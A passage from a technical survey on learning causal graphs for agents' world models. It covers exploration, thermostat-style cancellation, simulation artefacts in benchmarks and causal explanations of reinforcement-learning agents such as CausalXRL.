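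Their theory implies that the data needed grows as 1/σⁿ for n agents. At σ = 0.1, each extra agent multiplies the data needed by ten, because the rare events are now combinations of the agents' unusual actions. They proved this only for environments with finitely many states, and treat it as a rough guide elsewhere. They also advise against adding uniform random actions to a real robot without a separate safety layer.

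Ghosh and colleagues used PCMCI+, a time-series algorithm that can find delayed effects. In one test, a door opened three steps after an agent toggled it. The algorithm found none of the true mechanism when it could use data from only the previous one or two steps, and about 60% when it could use the previous three.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs predicted unfamiliar behaviour better, but this was because greater randomness in the data improved both the graphs and the predictions. Among models trained at the same σ with full observation, those without a graph did as well as those with one. A graph did help when agents saw only part of the environment or when the layout changed, and a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none.

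More randomness isn't always better, because random actions may never reach the situations that are useful to learn from. A robot that moves its arm at random, for example, will seldom pick up a kettle. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on a household robot benchmark fell from 81% to 64% when the model learned from random actions instead of recordings of trained policies. Those percentages measure completed tasks, not correct arrows.

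### Objects, pixels and experiments

Yu and colleagues reduce the number of tests by grouping objects into classes. In a building with ten identical flats, CDL would run a separate test for every pairing of a heater with a flat. Their method runs only two tests, one for whether a heater warms its own flat and one for whether it warms another flat, and each test uses data from all the flats. In a StarCraft game with 66 variables, learning the graph took their method 66 seconds, compared with 716 for CDL. In a small game about a mouse that avoids monsters, their method found the correct graph every time, while four others scored between 90.4% and 94.7%.

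The method assumes that all objects in a class behave alike. If the heater in one flat were broken, the graph would still have an arrow from it to the room. Yu and colleagues offer a version that learns individual differences, but objects in the same class still share the same arrows in its graph.

CDL needs a list of state variables, but a robot with a camera has only pixels. The 2025 object-centric model first uses pre-trained vision networks to pick out objects, then learns which of them interact at each moment. Arrows learned directly by a network were more accurate than those found by applying CDL's independence test to each pair of objects, particularly in scenes with many objects. The model still depends on the vision network to find the objects, and mostly works for categories it has already seen.

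Other recent methods change how the agent explores or what the algorithm returns. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) rewards the agent for reaching situations where its actions have the most influence. One version had perfect scores on the chemical chain and collider, where CDL's scores were already almost perfect. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) estimates a probability for each arrow instead of returning one graph. This seems a sensible response to the threshold problem, since it shows an engineer which arrows are doubtful. Early in training, when data was scarce, models built this way led to more reward than larger ones.

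Experiments can reveal the direction of arrows that more observation can't. In a controlled test in *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026), an algorithm that intervened on the scene found the true graph. Adding the same number of records from observation alone left six links without a direction. Choosing the interventions cleverly required no less data than intervening on each variable in turn. The full system still made large errors in harder environments, scoring 0.24 and 0.28 in two of them on a measure that combines missed and false arrows, where 1 is perfect.

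*Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) studies chain-reaction machines in which one object sets off another. Its method blocks one object at a time and records which others no longer move. With enough repetitions, it found the exact graph in at least 95% of trials. Methods that relied on which objects collided, or on which moved first, made large errors. When two chains run side by side, a domino in one may fall just after an unconnected domino in the other.

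### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model trained on plenty of text about heaters could propose the heater's graph without any data from the agent's transitions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Causal-aware Large Language Models*. They give a language model a description of a scene in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and it outputs arrows such as tree → wood and wood → wooden pickaxe, along with wrong ones such as tree → stone.

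The agent then checks the suggestions by experiment. To test tree → wood, the program surrounds the agent with trees, has it chop one, and looks at whether its supply of wood changes. The corrected graph helps the language model choose goals for the agent. Scores summarise the agent's success at 22 achievements, as percentages, after a million steps:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 18.9 |
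| Without the causal graph | 14.9 |
| With the graph but without the experiments | 14.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 15.6 |

The experiments therefore made the graph useful, because an unchecked graph was no better than no graph. Chen and colleagues say the unchecked graph was worse than none, but the difference between 14.9 and 14.7 is well within the variation between runs.

Their written rule for the experiments is wrong, though. It rules out a causal relationship when P(effect | do(cause)) equals P(effect | cause). These probabilities are equal when the heater's agent tosses a coin, yet the heater warms the room. A correct test compares the effect under different settings of the cause, which is closer to what chopping the tree does.

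Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PillagerBench*, gave a language model a similar job in two-minute team games in Minecraft. The model lists actions with their causes and effects (for example, crafting bread requires wheat and produces bread) and extends the list after each game from the players' messages and inventories. An earlier Minecraft agent called Adam checked each relation by experiment, but Schipper and colleagues removed this step because the games were too short. Their program also never deletes relations, so mistaken ones stay in the graph.

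The graph made little difference. The team averaged 13.05 points with it and 12.80 without it. Its win rate was slightly higher with the graph, but its average margin was better without it. The written rules of the games already covered most of what the graph could contain, so these games may be a poor test of the idea.

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, argue that language models shouldn't supply arrows, directions, prior probabilities or conclusions. A suggested arrow may come from the data, from common beliefs in the model's training text, from the wording of the prompt or from an invented mechanism, and nobody can separate these sources once the graph is finished. They propose that language models instead check data for problems, explain what each algorithm assumes and help people read the results. Their online platform, causal-learn+, works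 this way and leaves the discovery to standard algorithms.

Discovery arguably always uses knowledge from outside the data. The PC algorithm lets an analyst forbid or require certain arrows, and CDL assumes that effects come after causes. Zheng and colleagues accept such constraints if a person approves them openly, but they worry that a constraint might enter unnoticed and that readers might then mistake the resulting arrow for a finding. If a constraint from a language model required an arrow from the heater to the room, the graph would contain that arrow even in a house where the heating element had burned out.

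Their argument is strongest for subjects such as personality psychology, their own example, where researchers have questionnaires but few ways to experiment. It is weaker in Crafter, where the agent can chop down a tree and see what happens. There, a language model's guess is an easy way to decide what to test first, and its source doesn't matter much as long as someone runs the test.

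## Why an arrow learned from data may be wrong

A discovery algorithm can return a wrong graph even when the log is long and the program has no bugs. One reason, which applies particularly to agents, is that these algorithms rely on associations between variables, and an agent that controls its environment well removes many of them.

### A heater that works too well

Suppose the heater can produce any amount of heat, and the room keeps no heat from one step to the next. If we measure each variable as a difference from its average, the system could be

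R = O + H + N

H = −O + E

where R is the room temperature, O the outdoor temperature, H the heat output and N the draught. E is any departure by the agent from its usual rule. O, N and E are independent and follow normal distributions, with a variance of 25 for O and 1 for N. The true graph of O, H and R has three arrows: O → H, O → R and H → R.

If the agent always follows its rule, E is 0 and the heater fully offsets the weather. The first equation becomes R = O − O + N = N, so the room temperature is uncorrelated with the weather and the heater, although both affect it. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) calls this pattern "Friedman's thermostat", after the economist Milton Friedman, who used a thermostat as an analogy for a central bank that controls the money supply. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical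 theories* (2021) points out that someone who didn't know how a thermostat works might conclude that the weather affects energy use and that nothing affects the indoor temperature.

If the agent now departs from its rule at random, so that E has a variance of 1, the room temperature becomes R = E + N. The table shows the ordinary correlation between each pair of variables and the *partial* correlation, which is the correlation that remains after controlling for the third variable.

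| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R and H | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| R and O | 0 | 0.70 |
| O and H | −0.98 | −0.99 |

The ordinary correlation between the heater (H) and the room temperature (R) is low because most of the variation in H only offsets changes in the weather. Among steps with the same outdoor temperature, H varies only through E. E accounts for half the variance of R, so the correlation rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

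The PC algorithm returns the wrong graph for this system if it isn't given the time order. O and R are independent without conditioning on anything, so the algorithm deletes the line between them, which leaves O – H – R. Since it separated O and R without conditioning on H, it treats H as a collider and returns O → H ← R. In this graph, the room affects the heater, and neither the weather nor the heater affects the room.

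More data won't correct the mistake, because the correlation between O and R is exactly zero. Too little data can make it worse, because an analyst needs about 200 independent rows for an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 at the usual 5% significance level. With far fewer rows, PC would probably also delete the line between H and R, so nothing would appear to affect the room.

A test that conditions on all the other variables, as Causal Dynamics Learning does, finds the partial correlations of 0.71 and 0.70 and keeps both arrows into R. As in the earlier examples, this works only if the time order is known and the agent's actions are partly random.

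Approximate cancellation can also cause trouble. If the agent makes up for 98% of the weather, so that H = −0.98 × O + E, the correlation between O and R is 0.07, and it takes about 770 rows to have an even chance of detecting it. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) discusses why such near misses matter. Even if effects almost never cancel exactly, faithfulness alone can't guarantee a uniform rate of convergence to the true graph across all systems. One extra assumption that makes this possible is *strong faithfulness*, which requires every association the graph allows to exceed some minimum size. Violations of strong faithfulness have nonzero probability and become much more common as graphs get larger and denser.

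### Controllers that react to the room

The heater above compensates for the weather by reading it, but most thermostats only measure the room. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated controllers of this kind. In heater terms, the simplest one works like this:

rate of change of H = k × (target − R)

R = H + O

The controller keeps raising its output while the room is too cold and lowering it while the room is too warm. Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds. The disturbances changed over about a second, and the controller reacted within about a hundredth of a second. In these runs, a correlation smaller than about 0.05 was indistinguishable from zero.

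| Pair | Direct effect between them? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heater and room | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and room | yes | 0.043 |
| Weather and heater | no | −0.999 |

Only the two variables with no direct connection are strongly correlated, so an analyst could easily conclude that this thermostat measures only the weather, when it doesn't measure the weather at all. Kennaway found the same pattern in longer runs and with different settings, and concluded that methods that require faithfulness don't apply to such systems.

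That conclusion is right about methods like PC, which delete an arrow after finding a single independence. A test that conditions on all the other variables assumes less. If the log includes the weather, the heater and the room are perfectly correlated given the weather, because R = H + O. But a log rarely includes every disturbance. In another simulation, Kennaway treated a tenth of the disturbance's variance as unrecorded. The controlled variable equals the output plus the whole disturbance, but its correlation with the output plus the recorded part was only 0.13, because the unrecorded part was about seven times as large as the small fluctuations that the controller let through. A better controller would have made those fluctuations smaller and the correlation even weaker.

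Sampling too infrequently can hide a causal link. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies at random and the samples are far enough apart, the current and voltage readings are almost independent, and no statistical test can show that one determines the other. An hourly log of a thermostat that reacts within minutes has the same weakness, because it records the results of control but not the adjustments that produced them.

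### Simulations that contain a clue

To measure how often an algorithm makes mistakes, researchers need systems whose true graph they know, so they mostly use simulations. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that data from common simulations contain an unintended clue to the arrows' direction.

Imagine three rooms in a row, where each room passes its temperature changes on to the next and adds a draught of its own:

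A = N₁

B = A + N₂

C = B + N₃

If each draught has a variance of 1, the rooms' variances are 1, 2 and 3. Variance accumulates along the arrows, so someone who knew nothing about the building could guess the causal order by sorting the rooms by variance.

Reisach and colleagues measure this pattern with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. The three rooms have three such paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C), and variance rises along all of them, so varsortability is 1. A value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order. If the thermometer in room A reads in Fahrenheit, A's variance becomes 3.24. Variance then rises only from B to C, so varsortability drops to one third, even though the rooms have not changed.

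The pattern matters because some algorithms, including NOTEARS, choose the graph with the smallest total squared error. For a variable with no parents, the error is its whole variance. For a variable with a parent, it is the variance that the parent doesn't explain. These are the totals for rooms A and B:

| Units | Error of A → B | Error of B → A | Preferred graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Celsius | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
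| A in Fahrenheit | 3.24 + 1 = 4.24 | 2 + 1.62 = 3.62 | B → A |
| Both standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | neither |

In this example, replacing one thermometer reverses the learned arrow, and *standardising* the variables (rescaling each to a variance of 1) leaves the algorithm with no basis for choosing a direction.

Reisach and colleagues found an average varsortability above 0.94 in their simulated linear systems and above 0.71 in commonly used non-linear ones. The linear systems had 10 to 50 variables, and the size of each effect was a random number between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of such effects are larger than 1, which is usually enough to give the child more variance than its parent.

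*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* introduces a deliberately simple algorithm, *sortnregress*. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from all those before it, and keeps the arrows that help the prediction. On the original data, it matched NOTEARS and a similar algorithm called GOLEM. After standardisation, it was no better than the same procedure with a random order. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse after standardisation too, and recovered neither the true graph nor its Markov equivalence class. PC was unaffected because its independence tests don't depend on units.

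The drop may have another explanation. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) reports that Ng and colleagues have pointed out that NOTEARS assumes every variable has equally large noise. Standardising breaks this assumption, so we should expect a worse result. Ng and colleagues also found systems with high varsortability where such algorithms do badly. Under either explanation, an engineer who changes the units of a log may get a different graph.

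Standardised data can still contain clues to the causal order. In the three rooms, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C, because later rooms get a larger share of their variance from the room before. Independence tests can't tell a chain from its reverse, but for chains of ten variables, Reisach and colleagues found that a rule based on growing correlations picked the right direction 97% of the time on standardised data. With weaker effects, between 0.1 and 0.9 in size, it was right only 56% of the time. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) uses this pattern to define a second measure, *R²-sortability*, which doesn't depend on units.

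Real systems may or may not contain these clues. In measurements of 11 proteins in cells, Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57, and most algorithms did about as well as a random order or a graph with no arrows. Lohse and Wahl studied river flows and the Causal Chamber, a laboratory device whose causal connections researchers control. They report that variance tended to fall along the causal order in the rivers and rise in the chamber, so an algorithm that sorted by variance would do well in the chamber but reverse the order in the rivers. Lohse and Wahl suggest that scale can carry real causal information and that discarding it may be premature. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) treats the patterns in simulations as unrealistic and proposes a way to generate test systems without them.

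### How much of this applies to an agent's log?

The clue from variance is about the direction of arrows, which an agent's log already shows for any effect that takes at least one step. To measure how much this helps, Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, simulated time series of four to eight variables, with some effects delayed and others within the same time step. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of true arrows found with the share of drawn arrows that are correct, and have a maximum of 1.

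| Method | Original data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS (NOTEARS for time series) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The random order applies only to effects within the same time step, since dates settle the direction of the others. Random ordering with dates was enough to score 0.79. Variance could reveal the direction of only one to three arrows in each graph. A log where every effect takes at least one time step would have no such arrows.

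However, scale can also show which arrows exist. Reisach and colleagues describe a competition on climate time series in which the size of a regression coefficient helped show whether a link was real. Ordinary regression on the original data beat the causal discovery algorithms.

Six of the eight discovery methods that Ferdous and Gani tested couldn't run if the log had any missing values. The better of the other two scored 0.75 when a random 20% of the values were missing, but 0.62 when each variable's highest values were missing. A thermometer that cuts out on hot days would leave the second kind of gap. These scores are somewhat optimistic because Ferdous and Gani chose the settings for most methods by comparing each method's output with the true graph on a separate run.

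### Rankings that don't carry over

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 discovery methods on 1,200 simulated systems. They generated 1,000 of these automatically, built 100 around everyday processes, such as how wildfire smoke affects people who shelter at home, and based 100 on scientific formulas. They also used 13 real datasets with published graphs. These are the F1 scores of three neural networks that had trained in advance on large collections of example systems:

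| Method | Generated | Everyday processes | Formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Given only observations, FoundCause was the best of the 18 methods on all three kinds of simulated system, but it did much worse on real data, where CDFM came first. Li and colleagues warn that a network may test well because it trained on similar systems. The real-data scores also have problems, because experts drew many of the published graphs, nobody has independently verified them, and a few datasets have a large effect on the averages.

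On the generated systems, PC had an F1 score of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for a method that put the variables in a random order. F1 understates how well PC did, since PC's graphs needed about half as many corrections (an average of 115, compared with 218).

In a separate test on systems with 30 variables, lengthening the log from 100 to 1,000 rows raised FoundCause's score from 0.43 to 0.64, but lengthening it to 10,000 rows raised the score only to 0.66. Two other neural networks did worse with 10,000 rows than with 1,000.

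### Dated actions that are not random

A panel of company records is closer to an agent's log, because it has dated actions followed by changes in state. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) follows 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Its data cover 71 types of action, such as personnel changes and exit plans, and 11 financial measures, such as revenue. Annotators who hadn't seen the data judged which actions directly affect which measures.

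For each action, the researchers took one measure that the action directly affects and one that it doesn't, and checked which of the two a method ranked higher. Guessing would be right about half the time. The discovery methods were right 53% to 70% of the time, and a simple correlation between each action and later values of each measure was right 82%.

Some of that 82% comes from the measures themselves. A rule that ignored the data and used only how often the annotators had linked each measure to other actions was right 86% of the time. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing different actions on the same measure, simple correlation scored 64% and the best discovery method 58%, a difference within the margin of error. The discovery methods were therefore no better than simple correlation on either comparison, even though the researchers had used the annotators'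 answers to choose settings for all but two of them, which were too slow to tune this way.

The paper traces part of the failure to features that an agent's log could share:

- **Rare actions.** To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, an analyst would need about 752 examples of the action. Forty of the 71 actions had fewer, and they accounted for 132 of the 222 direct effects.
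- **Actions that occur together.** The typical action shared its quarter with another action by the same company 89% of the time. If an agent always closes the blinds when it turns on the heater, its log can't show which of the two warmed the room.
- **Extreme values.** The most extreme 1% of rows made up between 27% and 76% of each measure's total squared size, so a few companies could dominate the estimates.

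Jonnalagedda and colleagues also ran a statistical test using the variables that were correct to condition on according to the annotators' graph. If that graph is right and complete, associations without a direct effect should disappear, but 64% to 83% of those that the test had detected remained. Unrecorded common causes or mistakes in the graph could explain this. All the annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct effects, so a low score doesn't prove that a method failed.

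### Choosing what counts as a fair test

Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers have no shared standards for comparing these assumptions and tests. They see a benchmark as a set of assumptions about which systems matter, even if nobody states them. In their example, the algorithm FLOP identifies a graph only up to Markov equivalence, while DirectLiNGAM can identify every arrow if the noise isn't normally distributed. FLOP was still more accurate on random graphs of 50 variables with suitable noise, because those graphs have few equivalents. On chains of 50 variables, which have many equivalents, FLOP had to pick directions at random and DirectLiNGAM was more accurate.

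Removing a clue from a simulation can also introduce a new problem. Kugler and colleagues show that one method of removing the variance pattern restricts effect strengths to a range where effects are more likely to nearly cancel each other. They suspect that no benchmark can be neutral, and they ask researchers to vary each assumption gradually until a method fails and report where it does.

Even faithfulness can depend on the type of test. Kugler and colleagues give this example:

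X₂ = X₁ + N₂

X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

If X₁ and the noises all have a variance of 1, X₂ and X₃ have zero correlation, although X₂ directly affects X₃. An algorithm that uses correlations would delete the arrow between them. But if the noises aren't normally distributed, X₂ and X₃ are still dependent, and a more general test could detect this. Such a test wouldn't help with the heater, because the weather and the room's temperature are completely independent in that example.

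A useful test of an algorithm that learns an agent's graph would vary how tightly the agent controls its environment. The algorithm might recover the heater's graph when E has a variance of 1 but fail when the variance is 0.01. A benchmark with randomly chosen effects will rarely include a good controller, so it will rarely test for this failure.

### Dates, random actions and experiments

Many of these tests concern an analyst who has a table of observations and nothing else. An agent's designer usually has more. Kugler and colleagues suggest that it is realistic to assume a known time order when researchers measure variables at known times, and that the usual practice of ignoring it may be the contrived one. The designer can also have the agent act at random, or set variables directly. Each remedy removes different errors:

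| Error | Time order | Random actions | Setting variables directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrow points the wrong way | removes it, if the log is fine enough | remove it for arrows out of the action | removes it |
| The policy cancels a real effect | does not restore the arrow | restore it, if the actions ignore the state or the test conditions on everything else | restores it, if the controller is off |
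| The action never varies in a given state | no help | remove the problem | removes the problem |
| A hidden cause affects the action and the outcome | no help | remove the false arrow | removes it, if someone sets the action |
| A hidden cause affects two state variables | no help | no help | removes the false arrow, if someone can set one of them |
| The effect is rare | no help | help only if they reach the right situations | helps, if someone repeats it in those situations |

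The heater's output comes before the room temperature it affects, so time order rules out the arrow from the room to the heater that PC drew in the first example. But PC would still delete the line between O and R, giving the graph O → H → R. An engineer might then conclude that the weather affects the room only through the heater, and that the walls are perfectly insulated. To recover the missing arrow, the algorithm also has to condition on the heater.

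Correct dates and conditioning on every recorded variable can't remove the effect of a hidden common cause. Suppose the departures from the rule come from a resident who feels a draught and turns up the heater to offset half of it. The log has the correct dates but doesn't include the draught. E is now −N/2 instead of random, so R = N/2. Among steps with the same outdoor temperature, the correlation between heat and room temperature is −1, so the heater appears to cool the room.

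Random actions solve this problem. If the agent adds a random amount X to the heater's output and records it, the draught can't affect X, so each extra degree of heat in X goes with one extra degree in the room, which is the true effect. The financial panel shows why randomness matters. It records when companies acted, but they didn't choose their actions at random, and the discovery methods couldn't beat simple correlation.

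Exploration makes the room's temperature vary more, by an amount that depends on how the agent explores. If the heater's output doesn't depend on the weather and varies at random with a variance of 1, PC finds the correct arrows O → R and H → R, even without dates. But the heater no longer offsets the weather, so the standard deviation of the room's temperature rises from 1 degree to more than 5. If the agent instead keeps its usual rule and adds random changes with the same variance, the standard deviation is only 1.4 degrees. PC would still fail on this log, but a test that conditions on all the other variables would work. Random changes with a variance of 0.01 would hardly affect the room, but an analyst would need about 390 rows, instead of a handful, for a 50% chance of detecting the heater's effect.

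Randomising the heater doesn't prevent wrong arrows between other variables. If unrecorded sunlight warms both the room and a thermometer in the hall, an algorithm may still draw an arrow from the hall reading to the room temperature. An engineer can check this arrow by holding a lit match to the hall thermometer and seeing whether the room gets warmer.

Experiments on a variable that an agent controls are harder to interpret. Kennaway describes a candle next to a thermostat. The thermostat turns down the furnace, so the candle cools the rest of the room. An engineer who brings a portable heater into a room with a good thermostat may see almost no change in temperature and wrongly conclude that the heater does nothing. The engineer would do better to fix the furnace's output first. Still, when a variable stays constant though it should move, this suggests that something is controlling it,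 which Kennaway calls the "Test for the Controlled Variable".

Experimental data also helps some algorithms and not others. Li and colleagues replaced 200 of 1,000 observations with rows in which someone had set a variable. On the systems based on formulas, TabCausal's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.53, and that of AVICI, another neural network, rose from 0.33 to 0.41. Of two older methods, CDIS stayed at 0.23 and IGSP fell from 0.21 to 0.16. In a separate test, IGSP's score dropped from 0.40 to 0.13 when each experiment changed several variables at once. Li and colleagues think IGSP's tests need more rows for each kind of experiment.

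Nobody can set the weather, so inferring the arrow from O to R in a real building depends on time order and on the assumption that the log includes every common cause. In a simulator, an engineer can set the outdoor temperature and watch the room temperature. This tests the arrow in the simulator's equations, which may model heat leaking through the walls at a different rate from the real building, or omit the leak entirely.

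## Learned graphs as explanations for people

People who watch an agent often want to know why it did something, and some researchers use a causal graph to explain it. The explanation can fail because the arrows are wrong or because people misread correct ones, and most studies check for only one of these problems.

### Arrows with actions attached

An *action influence model* is a structural causal model with an action attached to each arrow. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced these models to explain the behaviour of trained agents. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that influences it. For the heater, ignoring draughts, the room's next temperature has two equations:

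- heater on: R′ = 0.8 × R + 0.2 × O + 2
- heater off: R′ = 0.8 × R + 0.2 × O

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building an army and destroying the opponent's. The graph has nine state variables and four actions. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, a program follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports the two ends of the chain. The resulting explanation is that the agent built it to have more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

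The program can also explain why the agent didn't do something else, such as build barracks. It works out the conditions under which its model would favour barracks, which in this example include three supply depots. The agent has only one depot, so the program answers that the agent needs more.

Madumal and colleagues drew the arrows by hand and used regression to learn the equations from the agent's experience. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the hand-crafted graph as the method's shortcoming. But even a perfect graph of this kind describes what actions do to the environment, not how the agent chooses them. In the earlier example, one heater agent reads the room thermometer and the other ignores it. The heater warms the room equally in both cases, so both agents would get the same graph and the same explanation, that the agent switched the heater on to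 warm the room. According to the survey, a later version of the method adds a decision tree of the agent's policy. This tree could show the difference between the two agents, provided its data included cases where they behave differently.

### Testing the explanations on 120 people

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft agent, and three of the groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. All the participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong answer earned none.

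| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without an explanation had learned very little. People given the ordinary causal explanation scored significantly higher than those in the bottom two rows, but people given the more detailed one did not. None of the explanations significantly affected how much people trusted the agent.

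The "relevant variables" group also saw a small diagram next to the text, so having a picture can't explain the causal group's advantage. But nobody saw the causal text without its diagram, so we can't tell whether the arrows helped beyond what the text did.

### Learning the arrows instead

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removed the need for a hand-drawn graph. The program finds the arrows with the same kind of independence test as Causal Dynamics Learning. A neural network then learns how much each parent matters under each action, and the program hides the parents that matter little. To explain a choice, the program simulates the next few steps and highlights the paths from the current state to the rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, for example, the engines change the craft's speed and rotation, which then change its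 tilt and distance from the landing site.

In a StarCraft task, the learned graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money at the next step, though human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues concluded that the agent hadn't explored enough for this effect to show up in the data. They could spot the error because they knew the game. In an unfamiliar environment, a reader might wrongly take a missing arrow to mean that one variable has no direct effect on another.

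The spacecraft graph had a similar gap. The variable for whether the craft had come to rest had no parents, and Yu and colleagues again blamed a lack of suitable data. They also inferred that coming to rest was not important to the agent's policy. This doesn't follow, because an agent could care a great deal about an outcome even if it appears in the log too rarely for a test to find its causes.

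### How CausalXRL builds a graph

Attaching an action to each arrow becomes awkward when a player commands many units at once. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, designed a method for such games. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which a blue agent plays against a red program. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce three kinds of fighter, called Light, Heavy and Ranged. The method works like this:

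1. Experts choose the variables. In MicroRTS these are counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red Heavy units.
2. A program replays recorded games and saves a row whenever one of the counts changes.
3. For every ordered pair of variables, the program fits a model that predicts the change in the second variable from the first variable and the other counts. The model adds up many small regression trees, and it gives a range of plausible estimates instead of a single number. (Its full name is Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART.)
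4. The program uses this model to estimate how the change in the second variable would differ if the first variable were one standard deviation above its average instead of at its average.
5. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all on the same side of zero. A range from 0.1 to 0.5 gives an arrow, while a range from −0.1 to 0.5 doesn't.

The result is a *global* graph of the recorded games. The same models can also produce a *local* graph for one moment in a game, with a strength and a sign for each arrow. In one local graph, blue barracks increase the number of blue Ranged units, which reduce the number of red Heavy units. The agent then built a Ranged unit, which destroyed a red Heavy.

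The method is fast because it needs only one model for each ordered pair. With 14 variables, it took half a second, compared with 20.9 seconds for the PC algorithm and 7.4 for FCI.

The 95% rule may be less conservative than Zhang and colleagues say. The 14 variables make 182 ordered pairs, so we would expect about nine false arrows if the ranges behaved like ordinary 95% confidence intervals and no variable affected any other.

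The third step is also weak because its model predicts the change in a variable from other counts, which don't include the variable's current value. For the heater, this would mean predicting the change in room temperature without knowing the room temperature. On freezing days, a room at 25 degrees with the heater off loses five degrees, and a room at 15 degrees with the heater on loses one. The heater adds two degrees, but it seems to add four because warm rooms lose heat faster and the agent leaves the heater off in them.

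### What the counts leave out

To read the estimates as causal effects, Zhang and colleagues assume that their variables include everything relevant. This is hard to accept for MicroRTS because the counts omit the position, health and current action of every unit, all of which are recorded in the 6,912 numbers that represent the game's board.

Suppose the red army approaches the blue base. The agent builds Ranged units to defend it, and the attackers kill some of the blue workers. The counts don't include how close the army is, so the method could draw an arrow with a negative sign from blue Ranged units to blue workers, which would wrongly imply that building Ranged units reduces the number of workers.

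The graph also has no nodes for the players' actions. Zhang and colleagues explain that one arrow may combine many simultaneous actions by both sides, so labeling it with a single action would make little sense. But without action nodes, the arrows depend partly on the agent's policy, as in the heater graph without H. An arrow from blue barracks to blue Light units depends on both the rules of the game and the agent's habit of building Light units. The arrows also depend on the red player, which in these experiments was always the program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition.

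Zhang and colleagues included the time elapsed in the game in their models, since many counts rise or fall together as a game goes on. They left it out of the local drawings to avoid misinterpretation. This makes the drawings simpler, but a reader can't tell from them that the estimates compare moments at similar stages of the game.

### Loops and fragile arrows

In the same local graph, blue Heavy units and blue Ranged units each reduce the other's number. As in other summary graphs, this loop is consistent because each arrow runs from the current count of one unit type to a later change in the count of the other. Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a trade-off in what the agent produces.

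The evidence for this loop is fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues redrew an example global graph with stricter and looser rules. Raising the required share of estimates from 95% to 99% removed three arrows, including both arrows between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units.

Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavy units. These two arrows are therefore missing from the standard 95% graph, although anyone can confirm from the game's rules that bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavy units. One possible reason is that a player's number of bases rarely changes, which leaves the method with little to compare.

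### Behaviour, not reasoning

Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as "human-interpretable causal surrogates" of the policy's behaviour. They intend the graphs to match what the agent does in the recorded games, and don't claim to recover its internal reasoning or the computations in its neural network.

This description is right because the method doesn't use anything from inside the network. It would produce the same graph for any two agents with identical records, even if one planned several moves ahead and the other followed a fixed list of rules. A chain from barracks through Ranged units to red Heavies therefore doesn't show that the agent built the barracks *in order to* destroy Heavies. Someone could test this by removing the red Heavies at that moment and checking whether the agent still built Ranged units.

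### Why predicting actions does not validate the arrows

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their graphs match the agents' behaviour by using them to predict actions. For this test, they added the actions as nodes. They compared the predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree, which could use all the state variables.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
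| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

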